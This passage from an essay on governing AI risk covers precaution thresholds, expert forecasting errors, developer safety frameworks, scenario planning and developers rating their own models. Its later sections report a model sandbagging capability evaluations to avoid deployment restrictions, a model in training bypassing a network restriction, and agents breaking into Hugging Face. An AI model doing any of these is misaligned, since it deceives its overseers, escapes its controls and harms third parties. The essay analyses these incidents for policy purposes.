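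The rule is weak because "cannot rule out" could describe a probability of 2% or 40%. Without a number, nobody can check whether a developer treats similar risks alike, or compare its caution with a competitor's. OpenAI's three tests could support at least a rough figure. Suppose 10% of models at this stage are High, and that all of the High models and a fifth of the others pass the tests. A model that passes then has a 36% chance of being High. OpenAI could publish such an estimate and revise it as it learned more about how well the tests work.

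### What later evidence showed

Later events support OpenAI's caution about cyberattacks. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that in July 2026, five months after GPT-5.3-Codex launched, OpenAI's agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw to break into Hugging Face. In November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, which it rates Critical for cybersecurity, to a small group of vetted customers. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports OpenAI's claim that the model helped develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown.

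GPT-6 Cyber came nine months after GPT-5.3-Codex, so its results can't show that the earlier model had High capability. They do suggest that OpenAI was right to expect such capabilities soon. Too much caution could lose benefits such as the newer model's 304 critical Linux findings, which OpenAI reported to the software's maintainers with proposed fixes.

For biology, the most direct evidence is a randomised trial that Hong and co-authors published in February 2026. They gave 153 novices a series of laboratory tasks that resembled steps in producing a virus. One group could use mid-2025 language models and the internet, and the other could use only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the main sequence of tasks, which was the primary endpoint, compared with 6.6% of the internet-only group.

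This result doesn't prove that Anthropic and OpenAI were wrong in 2025. The two percentages are 4 people out of 77 and 5 out of 76. By a standard approximation, they are compatible with AI cutting a novice's chance of success by three-quarters or nearly tripling it. A trial would need more than 300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%. The trial also provides little evidence about people with more training. The experts who tested ChatGPT agent thought it would particularly help graduate students and researchers with laboratory experience, although OpenAI's definition of High refers to novices.

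The precaution was sound if the developer's estimates of the probability of harm and the consequences of acting or not acting were reasonable given what it knew in 2025. Even a much larger trial with the same result would not settle that. A developer that adds safeguards at a 1% probability of harm should expect many false alarms, as the regulator does. The trial should still lower estimates of how much the models of mid-2025 could help novices, and a developer that wants to keep strict safeguards on those models should take it into account. The trial is much weaker evidence about the models of late 2026.

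### How human experts' forecasts have erred

Human forecasters have often underestimated AI progress. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters and experts how likely an AI system was to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The superforecasters gave a probability of 2.3% and the experts 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. Both groups also underestimated progress on other tests. In 2026 the institute found signs that the typical expert on a later panel was still underestimating AI progress.

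Expertise in AI may matter more than a good general forecasting record. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* says that AI experts have predicted the course of AI better than superforecasters have. Its author belongs to the movement that includes many of those experts, so he isn't a neutral judge, but the Olympiad forecasts fit his claim.

In its 2025 study of biological risk, the institute asked 46 experts and 22 superforecasters to estimate the yearly probability of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert estimate was 0.3%. It rose to 1.5% if AI could match a team of leading virologists at troubleshooting laboratory work, then fell to 0.4% with safeguards on AI models and mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders.

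Most of the experts expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but tests suggested that o3 had already done so by April 2025. Because the study's estimates were conditional, a government could switch from the 0.3% estimate to the 1.5% estimate as soon as it learned of the test results. The error in timing would have made a single overall probability useless.

A government also needs to know how much its own action would change the risk. The study estimates that safeguards and screening together would cut 1.1 percentage points from the yearly probability of an epidemic that kills at least 100,000 people. That would avert at least 1,100 deaths a year on average, a figure a government can compare with the cost of the two measures. But these estimates are opinions about an event so rare that nobody has a record of forecasting it well, and the experts had just been wrong about the capability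 itself.

### The missing AI forecasts

In the reasons they have published for their decisions, Anthropic and OpenAI rely on tests and expert judgement, not on probabilities from an AI forecaster. Few, if any, public documents show a developer or government using such a probability to decide whether a model is safe. Some start-ups sell forecasts to governments, but these sales don't show which decisions the forecasts influence. Google DeepMind has used human superforecasters to predict the risks of one of its models, according to an Astral Codex Ten article. The same article describes government use of AI forecasts mainly as a hope.

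It also describes how hard it can be to accept an unwelcome forecast. The author asked two AI forecasters about the chance of a treaty between the United States and China to slow AI development, enforced by monitoring data centres. One gave 1% and the other 2.2%. His movement has put much of its money and energy into such a treaty, and he decided that AI forecasters were probably not reliable on this question. He may be right, since they have less of a track record on unusual, long-term questions. But he made that judgement after seeing the answer, which a written reliance rule is supposed to prevent.

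Another obstacle is that a single probability isn't enough for officials. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) argues that decision-makers also need to know why an event is likely and what would make it more or less so. He works with Preseen, a company that sells AI forecasts, and thinks AI can provide this information cheaply enough for everyone to use it. The biological-risk study shows what the information could look like, with one probability for each combination of capability and safeguards.

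### Commitments triggered by test results

The frameworks of Anthropic and OpenAI are conditional commitments, which require the developer to take a certain step if a test gives a certain result. Like a reliance rule, a conditional commitment fixes the response before anyone knows which model will trigger it or how much money a delay would cost. But the company that writes the commitment also interprets the tests and can change the commitment. In August 2026, Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was revising its framework after Astra had come close to the Critical level.

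In February 2026, Anthropic weakened one of its main commitments, a promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that, under the new policy, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

A pause averts less damage if a competitor is likely to cause the same harm anyway, which is an argument for this condition. But companies that reason this way can bring about what they predict, like the two regulators who each expected the other to publish. In a close race, none of them has a significant lead, so none will pause.

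The companies have nevertheless delayed some work since then. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI model in training bypassed a network restriction and gained limited internet access. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. OpenAI also halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra and is introducing safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough. It expects the safety cases to slow its releases.

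On 30 November Anthropic announced that it had postponed the start of training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that no incident prompted the decision and that the company was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, considered six weeks substantial because leading American AI companies are often only a few months apart.

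Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models and would wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for research on later ones. Amodei called the delays costly, but *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares rose on the news. A share price can rise for many reasons, so this is only weak evidence that investors expected the delays to do little damage.

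Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Amodei could extend the delay if he was "not satisfied" with progress by January. That condition sets a review date but not a measurable standard. Outsiders could judge the decision more easily if the company also named the tests its new safeguards had to pass.

Amodei opposes stopping AI development altogether, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first. He has instead called for laws that would let regulators block the training or release of models with unacceptable risks. Under such a law, a company would lose less by waiting because its domestic competitors would have to follow the same rules, though developers abroad would not.

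### Scenarios without probabilities

The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) is a planning guide that describes five possible futures for AI without assigning them probabilities. AI progress slows in Slow Burn and Open Frontier, continues in Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, and accelerates sharply in Take-Off. The scenarios leave out any new action by the UK government so that departments can test how their own policies would perform in each.

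The office stresses that the scenarios are not predictions. For the first edition, it identified five major uncertainties and two extreme outcomes for each, which gave 32 combinations. Analysts removed the implausible and incoherent ones, leaving 13. Experts then voted for the five that seemed most diverse and informative, so readers have no reason to treat them as equally likely. The new edition updates the evidence and adds a sixth uncertainty.

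Without probabilities, a department can't calculate an expected loss, but it can still use minimax regret. Suppose the health ministry from the earlier example is deciding how to protect hospital computers. Preparing now and finishing later is cheaper if the threat stays small, but in the Take-Off scenario the attacks come before the work is finished. The losses in this example are invented.

| Policy | Slow Burn | Open Frontier | Take-Off | Largest regret |
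|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 10 | 100 | 96 |
| Prepare now, finish if needed | 1 | 4 | 30 | 26 |
| Full protection now | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Full protection has the smallest maximum regret. But if the ministry leaves out the Take-Off scenario, the maximum regrets are 6, 1 and 4, and preparing becomes the best policy. Whoever chooses the scenarios can therefore determine the policy without stating a probability.

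The ministry can deal with this without a precise forecast. If the other two scenarios are equally likely, full protection has the lowest expected loss whenever the probability of Take-Off is above about 5%.

Evidence can narrow the range of possible outcomes even when it doesn't settle the answer. The office argues that uncertainty of this kind, unlike risk, cannot be resolved by gathering data or calculating probabilities, but that is not a good enough reason to leave probabilities out. The office itself judges in the document that AI systems will "likely" be more autonomous by 2030. Scenarios are useful for finding policies that fail badly in some futures, but a department that must choose between two imperfect policies will often need at least a rough probability.

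Governments have also intervened over particular models, in one case citing national security concerns about new Anthropic models but giving few details. Sherwood News reports that Anthropic said the government had provided "verbal evidence" of a possible narrow way around the safeguards on its public model Fable 5. Anthropic played down the danger, which it had an interest in doing. Outsiders cannot judge whether the intervention was reasonable without a written record of the evidence and the probability officials had in mind.

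### When a developer assesses its own model

A developer that assesses its own model may be tempted to understate the danger, because a lower rating can mean an earlier release. In the regulator's example, reporting 3% instead of an honest estimate of 4.5% would be enough to get the weights published. But a developer can also gain from overstating the danger, since it can use a high rating to advertise how capable the model is. A regulator therefore can't correct for self-interest simply by raising every estimate.

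Developers also decide whether their own forecasts have come true. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it thought future models would soon be near or past its weapons threshold, and it applied ASL-3 to its next most advanced model. In November 2025 OpenAI predicted its models would reach High in cybersecurity "in the near future", and the following February it treated one as High. Both forecasts look accurate by the developers' own assessments. An outside body could score such forecasts if each had a date, a probability and a test that someone other than the developer would run.

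Outside testers already provide part of the evidence, as Irregular did for GPT-5.3-Codex. In November 2026 OpenAI began a pilot in which Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce assess its models and safeguards from inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out procedures for conflict-of-interest disclosure, cooling-off periods, dispute resolution and publication of results. Assessors with this access can check claims that outsiders can't, but they still depend on the developer for that access.

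The model under test may also distort the results. Apollo Research found that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes sandbagged, or deliberately did badly, on questions about its capabilities, including in biology and chemistry. In some cases its written reasoning mentioned avoiding restrictions on its deployment. This undermines any rule that treats a failed test as proof that a capability is absent. When OpenAI judges whether a model has crossed a threshold, it counts a refusal to answer as a success, so refusing can't make the model look safer, but this doesn't correct for deliberate wrong answers.

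Developers sometimes use AI systems to grade tests too. OpenAI used an earlier model, o1-preview, to grade ChatGPT agent's answers about biological threats, after checking the model's grades against a biosecurity expert's. Such checks matter more as the answers become harder for people to judge.

An AI forecaster built on the developer's own model would have a similar conflict of interest. The regulator can test for favouritism by giving the forecaster the same evidence twice, once with the developer's name and once with a competitor's, and comparing the probabilities. The regulator can also ask a forecaster from another company, but that company may gain if the developer's model is delayed. If the two forecasts differ enough to change the decision, the regulator should send the case to its panel of experts.
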